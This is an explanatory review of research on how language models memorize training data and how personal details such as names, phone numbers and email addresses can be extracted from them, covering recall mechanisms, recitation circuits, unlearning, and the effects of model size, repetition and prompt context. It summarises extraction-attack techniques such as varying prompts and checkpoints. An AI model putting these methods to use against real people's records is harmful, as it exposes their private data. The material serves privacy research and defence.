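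The results are mixed evidence on whether the training loss covered the input text. After fine-tuning on the pathology reports, Llama 3.2 1B often responded to a fragment of a report with a structured record, its usual training target, instead of continuing the fragment. This would be surprising if it had also been trained to continue reports. But fine-tuning on the discharge summaries made the model much more confident about the names in them, which is easier to explain if the loss covered those names.

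A model can memorize personal details when its training loss covers the full text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on student essays containing real names, email addresses and phone numbers, with every token counting towards the loss. The models memorized more of these details throughout training, including before the held-out loss reached its lowest point.

Data that appears only in the input can also leave traces, even though the model isn't graded on predicting it. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer questions about images, after adding a random username and user number to half of the images. The added text had nothing to do with the questions or answers. Neither model disclosed anything when asked about it directly, but a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish usernames that had appeared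 in the fine-tuning images from new ones.

They attribute the traces to coincidences within batches, the small groups of examples that a model processes before each update. If one username happens to appear on several images with the answer "yes", the update may make the model slightly associate the two. Such coincidences should cancel out over the whole dataset, but they can still affect individual updates. Consistent with this, the added text changed the updates more when the batches were smaller.

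The experiment used only five username and number pairs, so each appeared on roughly one image in ten, far more often than most people's details would appear in real data. The classifier detected only that a username had appeared in the training data. The models did not reveal the user number paired with it, and a redacted query would need that kind of link.

### Why did some models memorize answers they could see?

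The erased-page experiment seems to contradict the results for visible codes. In the study by Pinto and colleagues, every answer was on the page during training, yet Donut had memorized 63 of 4,654 answers (1.4%) at full resolution. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained four models on screenshots with visible codes. When the code was masked, the models recovered none in 6,912 tests, whereas at Donut's rate they would have recovered about 94. The tests reused the same 72 codes, so they are not thousands of independent trials, but the difference is still striking.

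A likely way to reconcile the findings is that the model's ability to read the answer matters, not a person's. Neither study tested this interpretation across both settings. A serial number too blurred for Donut to read is much like a hidden code, which fits Pinto and colleagues' explanation for the extra memorization at low resolution. The disguised codes are similar, because the information was on the screen in a form that the model could not easily use.

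Poor reading could also account for the 63 answers at full resolution. Donut was the weakest reader of the three document models, and PaLI-3, which memorized the least, was the strongest. Donut may have memorized some answers early in fine-tuning, before it had learned to find and read them reliably. By contrast, the language models in the OpenAI study could copy codes from the start.

Other differences between the studies may contribute. A name or a place is easier to store than a random string, because the model has already learned many names and only has to link one of them to the page. A few of Donut's 63 answers may also be luck, since that count relied on a single comparison model.

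Models may memorize even answers they can read in the input if training continues for long enough. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters to find an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address in a dossier that contained all three. They then removed the dossier and measured whether the models still favoured the right details. Memorization began to rise only after the held-out loss had reached its lowest point. One interpretation is that the models had by then learned as much as they could about reading dossiers in general, and could reduce the training loss further only by storing individual answers.

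The identity-document study by Xu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these results. Their models leaked document numbers after 15 passes over images that displayed those numbers, but it is unclear how well the models could read them during training. A direct test would repeat the screenshot experiment with visible codes at several levels of blur. If the effect depends on whether the model can read the codes, exposure should rise from chance towards the level seen with hidden codes as the visible ones become unreadable.

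## How does a question bring back text stored in the model?

When a prompt brings back a phone number from training, the model computes the number from the prompt and its weights, one token at a time. It has no file of training documents to search. Researchers understand the outline of how this works, mostly from small models, but they are less sure where in a model a particular passage is stored.

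### One recall, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and each layer updates these vectors. Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the last word's vector can include information about a name twenty words earlier. The feed-forward part, also called an MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately.

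Many researchers interpret the feed-forward part as a kind of memory, an idea that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. In the version given in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), it computes

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector. Training gives each unit i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the incoming vector matches the key, and the function σ turns that match into a strength. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its strength. A key might respond to a certain name, for example, and its value might make certain next tokens more probable.

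Suppose the training data included the invented sentence "Dr Varga's direct line is 4471", and a prompt contains everything except the number. If the model has memorized the sentence, recall goes roughly like this:

1. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector.
2. Attention gathers information about "Varga" and "direct line" into the vector for the last token, "is".
3. That vector matches certain feed-forward keys, and their values push it towards "4".
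4. The model converts the final vector into probabilities, and "4" comes out on top.
5. The software adds "4" to the text and runs the model again, now with a slightly longer cue.

In a real model, steps 2 and 3 alternate through many layers, and many keys contribute at once.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, describe retrieval with a simplified model. Attention produces a query q from the text so far, and the memory holds a key φ for each stored sequence. The probability of retrieving sequence μ is

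π_μ = exp(η q · φ_μ) / Σ_ν exp(η q · φ_ν)

where η controls how strongly the memory favours the best match, and the sum runs over all stored sequences. The probability of a next token is the total for the sequences that have that token in the next place.

Suppose the memory holds lines for Varga, Vargas and Jones, whose numbers begin with 4, 7 and 2. If their match scores (η q · φ) are 5, 3 and 0, the digit 4 gets a probability of 88%, 7 gets 12%, and 2 gets less than 1%. If someone also removed the surname from the prompt, all three lines might match equally well, and each digit would get a probability of one third. A redacted query therefore works best when the remaining text identifies a single record.

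Nguyen and colleagues tested this division of labour on small transformers trained on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which have no grammar or meaning to exploit. They trained one-layer models on one set of sequences and then on a new set, which made the models forget the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the models again predicted the first set better than chance. The feed-forward weights evidently held much of the information about particular sequences, while attention had learned a way of reading cues that worked for both sets.

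That reusable skill also made later memorization faster. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after seeing them once. This may help explain why larger language models need fewer repetitions to memorize text. However, random bits are very different from documents, because a model can also reduce its loss on documents by learning general patterns.

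### Switching off memorized passages

Locating a memorized passage in a full-sized language model is harder. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes two competing hypotheses: that models store knowledge mainly in feed-forward layers, and that attention matters more. Early studies of memorized text also had mixed results. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found memorization spread over many layers and components, but one attention head in a low layer seemed especially involved. (A head is one of several units in an attention layer that gather information in parallel.) This head attended mainly to rare tokens, and changing a few distinctive tokens early in a prefix could often disrupt the whole continuation. An unusual surname or reference number left in a redacted document may therefore be an important part of the cue.

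Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that start a recitation and those that keep it going. They used GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They then shortened each prompt until the model left the memorized text, at a point where one token separates recitation from new text. In a passage about a Polish weightlifter, for instance, the original has a full stop after "weightlifter", but the model continued with "who".

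The researchers compared pairs of similar prompts, one on each side of this divide. They copied the model's internal activity from one prompt into the other through only selected connections, and looked for the smallest set of connections, which they call a circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the effect.

Disrupting a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, was enough to interfere with the start of a recitation. Disrupting it during a recitation reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to about 13%. The circuit was found using Wikipedia text, but disrupting it also reduced accuracy on Enron emails from 86% to 3%. Disrupting random sets of connections had almost no effect. Disrupting another circuit, with only 14 connections, could stop a recitation already under way but had much less effect on whether one began.

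Starting a recitation was harder than stopping one. On computer code from GitHub, the 14-connection circuit raised accuracy on memorized tokens from 9.9% to only 12.8%. The whole model reached 77.6% when it had the right context. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced the internal activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from a matched prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a small intervention can interrupt recall in this model, but not that 141 connections contain the whole mechanism.

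Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact "trigger" controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is stored more widely. A later study of larger models is consistent with this. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter of the Pythia models contributed to learning 64 memorized passages. The contributions were spread across the model but strongest in the lower layers, and feed-forward layers contributed heavily.

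The researchers then set the most influential parameters to zero, except those that turn tokens into vectors. In Pythia 1B, zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 stopped the model from reciting the passages, while its loss on comparable non-memorized text rose by less than 0.1. Most of the zeroed parameters were in attention layers, and in models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could be enough to stop the recitation. If attention reads the cue, disabling it would block recall even with the stored text still in place. The researchers did not establish how these changes affect the models' other abilities.

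*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the attention heads important for memorization overlap heavily within one type of text, but are distributed differently across layers in different model families. An intervention designed for Pythia may therefore miss the relevant heads in another family.

### Can memorized text be separated from language ability?

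The evidence suggests that a model stores each passage in weights that are at best partly separate from the rest, so a developer may not be able to delete one passage without affecting something else.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is high for directions that matter to many texts and low for directions that matter to only a few, because changing the latter makes no difference to most of the data. They removed the low-curvature directions from three feed-forward layers of OLMo 2 7B, without specifying which passages to remove.

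| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model could still find an answer in a passage almost as well as before, but it lost much more of its ability to recall one from memory. Recall of rare facts suffered more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. A private person's phone number is presumably more like the rare facts, although the researchers did not test personal data. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

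The type of text also matters. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan trained models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 more that they repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One method, which finds and disables the neurons responsible for memorization, removed the random strings with little damage to the model but worked less well on the ordinary stories. The researchers argue that the model memorizes natural text using some of the same mechanisms it uses for language in general.

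Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, also found memorization entangled with general language ability. When they inserted new passages into the training of partly trained Pythia models, models from later in training were more likely to memorize them, even when the passages were unlike the rest of the data. Tests with random codes may therefore make memorization look easier to remove than it is for letters or medical notes. Ghosal and colleagues could separate memorization from general ability better, but they did so by reserving certain neurons for repeated texts from the start of training, whereas unlearning removes information from a finished model.

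### Why can stored text fail to answer a question?

Information can affect a model's probabilities without determining its output. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the loss distinguished training passages from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the model reproduced none of them. Small numerical differences can also change the output. When Eichin and colleagues retested passages that an earlier study had recorded as memorized, 10–20% were not reproduced exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

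Other text in the prompt can also affect whether a model recalls a passage. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the beginnings of 50,000 web passages, sometimes preceded by a related or unrelated document. They counted a passage as extractable if the model gave its next 32 tokens a combined probability above about one in nine million. Many passages met this threshold with or without the extra document, especially when the model was given a long beginning. For passages close to the threshold, the extra document often changed the outcome, usually by suppressing recall but sometimes by enabling it. The main comparison had no unseen passages as controls, so some of the high probabilities may reflect predictable text rather than memorization.

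Questions add another difficulty because their wording may be nothing like the training document's. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied this problem with synthetic biographies of invented people, which gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained models on everyone's biography, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Models trained on only one version of each biography could learn the text but answered almost none of the test questions. When training included several versions with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of them.

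Allen-Zhu and Li also examined the models' internal vectors. When the training data contained varied versions of a person's biography, the person's details could be read from the vectors for their name. When it contained only one version, the model tended to associate each detail with the particular words before it, so a question that contained only the name lacked the words needed to recall the detail. Varying some people's biographies also helped the models answer questions about others whose biographies had only one version. A model that has learned from many articles about celebrities may therefore be better able to answer questions about a private person's details.

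More recent experiments support part of this account but limit how far it applies to redacted queries. In the 2025 *FictionalQA* study, models became better at answering questions about invented events after training on several documents about each event. But the models that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on hidden codes could produce the codes without any variation in wording, because the test prompt was the same as the training input. A redacted query similarly contains most of the original cue, so it can succeed where a direct question fails. Consistent with this, recall dropped sharply when Pinto and colleagues reworded their questions.

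The order of the information matters too. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts in one order, such as a person's name followed by a description. The models could give the description from the name but did no better than chance at the reverse. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%.

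The training loss probably explains why a fact is easier to recover in the order it was written. On the sentence "Dr Varga's direct line is 4471", a left-to-right model is trained to predict the number from the name, but never the name from the number. The number would therefore be easier to recover from the name than the name from the number. If other training documents put the number first, the difference should shrink.

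Work from 2026 suggests the limitation depends on how the model was trained and how a tester uses it. For example, Wang and Asokan's diffusion models recovered some users' messages from the replies alone. The reversal curse makes it harder for a left-to-right model to generate the name, but a tester with a list of names can still rank them, as in the tests on masked text.

### Passages that seem forgotten and return

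A model may produce a passage that it couldn't produce at an earlier stage of training, even if it hasn't seen the passage again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages that appeared once, early in the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They kept only passages that a compression program could not shrink by more than about 20%, which excluded simple, repetitive text. At intervals during training, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted how many edits it would take to turn the output into the passage's next 64 tokens.

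Most of the passages were never memorized. For those that were, the number of edits rose and fell between checkpoints (saved copies of the model), with no overall trend towards forgetting. In one website disclaimer, the phrase "or party in question" was missing from the model's output at step 10,000 but present at steps 15,000 and 19,000.

The researchers suspected that later training acted like random noise, sometimes hiding a memory and sometimes revealing it. To test this, they selected passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the earlier model, added a little random noise to each one's weights, and kept the best output for each passage. The noisy copies recovered many of the passages about as well as the later model did.

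Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same procedure could not recover passages the model had never output during the period studied, or passages it had not yet seen. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four randomness settings did not reliably recover the hidden passages. But the hidden passages had a noticeably lower loss than other passages, so a developer could use the loss to look for them.

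An outsider could not easily use the noise method, because it requires access to the model's weights and needs the correct text to identify the best of 200 outputs. It is also hard to be sure the model saw each passage only once. The researchers counted two passages as repeats if they shared at least 30 consecutive tokens, but this check could have missed looser copies. Their published examples include a website disclaimer and an automated chat message, both of which probably exist in many similar versions.

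This may partly explain the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found that verbatim memorization requires a fair amount of repetition. Eichin and colleagues offer another explanation for why some rare passages last. They found that training on other data had little effect on memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer. It tended to overwrite passages that appeared more often, so the model needed to see those repeatedly. Their sample contained only passages that the finished model could recite, so they couldn't measure how often a model retains a passage it saw only once.

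Further training on unrelated material could therefore make an old detail easier to extract. Consistent with this, a model produced more correct Enron addresses after Zhang and Mireshghallah trained it on unrelated facts, although they did not test whether the cause was the same.

### How much can a model store?

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Because nothing in such data is predictable, any improvement in prediction has to come from memorization. A dataset of N sequences, each with S tokens drawn from V possibilities, contains

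H = N × S × log₂ V

bits of information. The researchers subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the trained model's help. A model that has memorized a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, so the sequence takes fewer bits to encode, and the saving is the amount memorized.

Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

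Other estimates are lower, partly because the researchers counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the limit at 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country. Nguyen and colleagues obtained 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with their random sequences. They counted only sequences that a model could predict with at least 90% accuracy, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial information.

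We can't tell from these totals whether a model has memorized one person's record. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If that capacity were spread evenly over the 15 trillion training tokens used for one recent model of that size, each token would get about 0.002 bits. A random four-digit code contains 13.3 bits, so no code would be recoverable. If the model instead used all its capacity for such codes, it could hold about 2 billion of them. Real models fall between these extremes, and they memorize some texts far more than others.

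## Which details are most likely to come out?

A detail is more likely to come out if it appears many times in the training data, if the model is large, and if the prompt contains a long stretch of the text that came before it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Later work has found that all three are more complicated, and that the likelihood also depends on when a record appears in training and which other records accompany it.

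### Model size

Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the dataset used to train the models. Few passages in the Pile recur hundreds of times, so a random sample would have contained almost none of them. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 passages at each level of repetition, from 2 copies to about 900, and repeated this for lengths of up to 500 tokens. They then tested whether the models could complete the last 50 tokens of each passage using greedy decoding.

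All three effects were roughly log-linear, which means that the extraction rate rises by a fixed amount whenever the quantity grows by a fixed factor. For model size, the relation was

extraction rate in % ≈ constant + 19 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

A model ten times as large could complete 19 percentage points more of the passages, and one twice as large about 6 points more. This trend fits the data almost perfectly, though it rests on only four models. The completion rates are unusually high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. The 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

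Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the researchers used GPT-2, which was trained on different web pages, as a control. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models did not complete more of the passages, so better prediction can't explain why larger GPT-Neo models did.

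This control is more reassuring for 50-token passages than for names. Szep and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models the text before names in private hospital letters. Before any fine-tuning, the model with 1 billion parameters supplied 4 correct names, the one with 4 billion supplied 12, and the one with 12 billion supplied 51. The models had presumably never seen the letters, so they must have inferred or guessed these names. A larger model can therefore appear to leak more names because it guesses better.

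Model size is a poor guide to how readily details come out when training settings differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained four models on screenshots with hidden codes. The largest, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, needed 16 appearances of each code for median exposure to reach the maximum, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B needed only 4. But the largest model's peak learning rate was one fortieth of theirs, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The effect of size also depends on the data. In the GPT-2 models that Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned, the share of training names that appeared in generated text rose with model size from 9% to 23% on court cases, but only from 6% to 7% on Enron emails.

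### Repetition

A few extra copies can make a detail much more likely to come out. In GPT-OSS-20B, the median exposure of hidden four-digit codes was 3.95 bits after 4 appearances, 8.90 after 8, and 13.29, the maximum, after 16. The typical code's rank rose from about 650th out of 10,000 to about 20th, and then to first. The number of appearances needed to reach the maximum varied between models and tasks, so there is no general number of copies below which a detail is safe. Carlini and colleagues also found that models reproduced passages with only a few copies, though rarely.

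Lukas and colleagues found that their models generated names roughly in proportion to how often the names appeared in the fine-tuning data. They contrast this with a study by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in which leakage of repeated passages grew faster than the number of copies. That study used models trained from scratch and looked at passages of any kind, which may account for the difference.

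Szep and colleagues found a much looser relation. They compared how often each name appeared in the German discharge summaries with how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it after fine-tuning, and fitted the line

number of extractions = 0.047 × number of appearances + 1.124

On the fitted line, a name with 100 more appearances has about five more extractions. The line accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between names (R² = 0.237), and the researchers conclude that frequency is a poor predictor of memorization.

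Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams analysed their data. Lukas and colleagues grouped names by number of appearances and averaged each group, whereas Szep and colleagues plotted names individually. Suppose that half of the names with 50 appearances come out ten times and the other half never do, while half of those with 100 appearances come out 20 times and the other half never do. The average doubles from 5 to 10, but the number of appearances is little help in predicting how often any one name comes out.

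Training also differed in that Lukas and colleagues' models learned to predict every word of the documents, including a name each time it appeared. In the hospital data, the loss may not have covered the names, in which case extra appearances would have done little to help the model learn them. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. As evidence, they point to personal details in document headers, which were among the most frequent in the collection but were memorized only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Another possible reason is that headers read much the same in every letter, so the text before a name does not identify a particular record.

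Both studies also counted a name wherever it appeared in the output, even in the wrong place, so common names could score highly by chance. The number of copies therefore helps predict which groups of details will leak most, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a model will reveal a particular person's name in the right place.

### When the record appears

A model tends to retain recent records better than early ones, as long as the learning rate stays constant. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 64 canaries with hidden codes, each appearing eight times. Moving the eight appearances from roughly the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. In the model's ranking of possible codes, the typical hidden code rose from about 1,040th place to about 90th.

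Many developers lower the learning rate during training, which can reverse the effect. The table shows the median exposure of codes that appeared eight times while training GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries.

| Position of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

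When the learning rate fell, the updates near the end were so small that the late codes scored little better than codes the model had never seen. The two training recipes also had different peak rates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the decline. However, all four screenshot models showed the same reversal in every run with matched peak rates. Under a falling rate, early codes still had the advantage when the researchers tested each group at about the same interval after its last appearance.

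The gap between copies also matters. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with a falling learning rate, codes that appeared twice had higher median exposure when the copies were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart, even when the last copy appeared at the same point. This may be because a longer gap puts the first copy earlier, when the learning rate is higher.

An outsider usually can't know when a model saw a given document or what the learning rate was at the time. A developer knows both, but if they place canaries at only one point in training, their test could badly underestimate or overestimate the risk to records that the model saw at other points.

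### Other people's records

How well a model memorizes one record can also depend on what else is in the training data. In the screenshot experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues followed 42 canaries that appeared one, two or four times, then repeated the training with 28 more canaries added that appeared 8 or 16 times. The original canaries kept the same codes, number of copies and positions, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B their median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 bits for those that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 bits for those that appeared twice.

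The effect was not universal, as median exposure in Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 2.43 to 2.03 for codes that appeared once. Higher exposure also did not usually make the codes easier to extract. Exact recovery did not change in any model for codes that appeared once or twice, and for codes that appeared four times it rose only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

The additional canaries also replaced 336 ordinary training examples, which may have contributed. An experiment with Qwen3-4B avoids this problem by changing only the order of the data. The researchers tested 64 codes that last appeared about 95% of the way through training, and 64 companion codes that last appeared either shortly before or shortly after them. Every code appeared eight times. Exposure was higher for 86% of the tested codes when the companions last appeared before them, with a median gain of 4.77 bits.

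The companions apparently did more than teach the model the format of the records, though the evidence is a single training run. When the researchers replaced them with 512 different canaries that appeared once each, median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 when the repeated companions came first and 1.91 with no companions. Repeated companions may teach a model to associate codes with the details around them, a skill it can then reuse. The small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on random bits also memorized new sequences faster after memorizing others. None of these experiments directly tests whether models learn such a skill.

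Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with real email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each once, and built ten datasets that contained 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. Each dataset included all the addresses in the smaller ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on each dataset for three passes, prompted each resulting model with 25,000 snippets of unrelated web text, and searched the outputs for addresses from the training data.

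When the researchers sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. Adding addresses also exposed more of those already in the smaller datasets, up to about 7.5 times as many. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on a larger dataset revealed more of the smaller dataset's addresses than the model trained on the smaller dataset alone. The comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests would be.

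Some of this increase could come from better guessing, since a model trained on more addresses has seen more examples of how people form them. The random codes in the OpenAI study rule out that kind of guessing, but they are artificial, and replacing training examples with them could have affected the results. Together, the two studies are good evidence that records interact, but they don't show how large the effect would be in another dataset.

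### Details that emerge later, or after a deletion

Borkar and colleagues also found addresses that a model revealed only at a later checkpoint, not at the first one after seeing them. They call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses in their experiments. For instance, later training on many other people called John might make an old address beginning with "john" easier to extract. To test whether later data was responsible, the researchers went back to the checkpoint before each address emerged and repeated the next stage of training without any text containing the names in the address. The model then revealed only 10 of the 177 addresses tested.

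The overlap seems to matter more than the passage of time. The researchers also repeated the training with fresh data, seven times for each of four addresses. The address emerged in only about 36% of these attempts, so it was not bound to come out eventually. Duan and colleagues suspected that random changes in the weights bring hidden passages back. Overlap is a more specific explanation, but both effects could occur.

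Removing data can expose other people's details too. The researchers deleted every address that a model had revealed under greedy decoding, fine-tuned the base model again, and repeated the same prompts, which produced different addresses. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts produced no more. Removing a random 10% of addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain this, because models retrained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than models retrained on the unchanged data.

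The newly exposed addresses already had relatively high probabilities under the original model, which suggests they had been almost extractable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorized data exposes another. Deleting one person's address could therefore make another person's easier to extract, even though an audit of only the first model's outputs would not have revealed that the second address was at risk.

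### How much of the surrounding text the prompt contains

Longer prompts usually recover more training data. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on a sample that favored passages repeated often in the training data. The model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

The benefit of a longer prefix may level off sooner for a name than for a passage. Szep and colleagues found that names became much easier to extract as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but lengthening it further brought only small gains overall. On the discharge summaries, a longer prefix sometimes made the original model worse at supplying names. A few sentences before the gap in a redacted document may therefore be almost as useful as several pages.

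The text also needs to be intact. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) reports that randomly masking or removing even a small share of the prompt's tokens sharply reduced extraction. A judgment with dozens of blanks may therefore be a much weaker cue than the same judgment with one name missing, although redactions usually cover particular kinds of words rather than random ones.

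### When a model almost recalls a detail

A model can fail to reproduce a number even when correcting one digit would let it complete the rest. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, illustrate this with the identity number 123 456 789. Given the first six digits, the model continues with 666, as though it had memorized none of the last three. But if someone replaces the first wrong digit with the correct 7, the model completes the number with 89.

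Their measure of partial memorization counts how many such corrections a suffix needs. For a suffix with n tokens, it is

k = Σₜ 1[ŝₜ ≠ sₜ]

where sₜ is the true token at position t, and ŝₜ is the token the model considers most probable after the prefix and all the true tokens before that position. The sum adds 1 for each mismatch. In the example, k is 1 and n is 3, while a passage that greedy decoding reproduces exactly has a k of 0.

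Chen and Shokri classify about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized, but this probably overstates memorization, since a model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. Comparing models is more informative. Larger Pythia models needed fewer corrections on average, which is consistent with the earlier results on size. Computer code and mathematics were more exposed than other text.

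The researchers recovered some ten-token suffixes that greedy decoding had missed by one or two tokens. They did this by comparing the target model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and favouring tokens to which the target model gave unusually high probabilities. The true token was often among the target model's five or ten most likely choices.

### Trying more than one prompt

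A passage that does not come out with one prompt may come out with another. More and colleagues tested 100,000 passages from the training data of the Pythia models and counted a passage as extracted if any of the prompts or models they tried reproduced it. Small changes to the prompt increased the number of extracted passages by more than 20%, using several checkpoints increased it by up to 50%, and combining the approaches doubled it. In a test on personal data, the combined approach extracted about one and a half times as much.

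Some passages came out only with a shorter prefix, and combining the results from a range of prefix lengths recovered more passages than even 500 tokens of context alone. Chen and Shokri treat shortening the prefix as having no advantage, which is fair on average but not for every passage. The extracted passages also varied between model sizes and checkpoints, so an older or smaller version of a model can reveal something that a newer or larger one does not. Lukas and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with names. The most repeated names came out of almost every model they tested, but the rest differed considerably from model to model.

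Extra attempts helped, but many passages still never came out. Extra attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so controls need the same number of attempts.

### What comes before the prefix

In practice, a prompt often includes instructions or retrieved documents before the text that a user wants completed. In the tests by Satvaty and colleagues on about 50,000 web passages, such additions sometimes changed whether a passage was extractable. To see how often, they compared the set of extractable passages when the prefix stood alone with the set when a related document came first. The measure of overlap is

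J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

| Model | Prefix length in tokens | Extractable with prefix alone | Extractable after a related document | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 0.91 |
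| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 0.73 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 0.95 |

Most passages were extractable either way, and the overlap grew with the length of the prefix. Across all the comparisons, including those with an unrelated document, the overlap was 0.64 to 0.80 for 32-token prefixes and 0.91 to 0.97 for 128-token prefixes. The researchers describe a core of passages that stay extractable whatever comes first and a margin of passages that are extractable in some cases but not others.

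The counts support the researchers' conclusion that context usually suppresses recall for short prefixes, but not for long ones. When Llama 3 8B was given a 32-token prefix, adding the related document made about 28 passages no longer extractable and 7 newly extractable. With a 128-token prefix, about 24 passages were no longer extractable and 37 became so. Adding a document to the prompt is therefore not a dependable safeguard, particularly against someone who has a long stretch of the original text.

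The text before a passage can greatly change a model's chance of reproducing it. One of the researchers' examples is Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", whose opening lines mention quietness and silence. Given only the poem's first 32 tokens, Llama 3 8B had about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of producing the next 32. When those tokens followed a text that began with a question about words for people who love silence, the chance rose to about 1 in 6,700.

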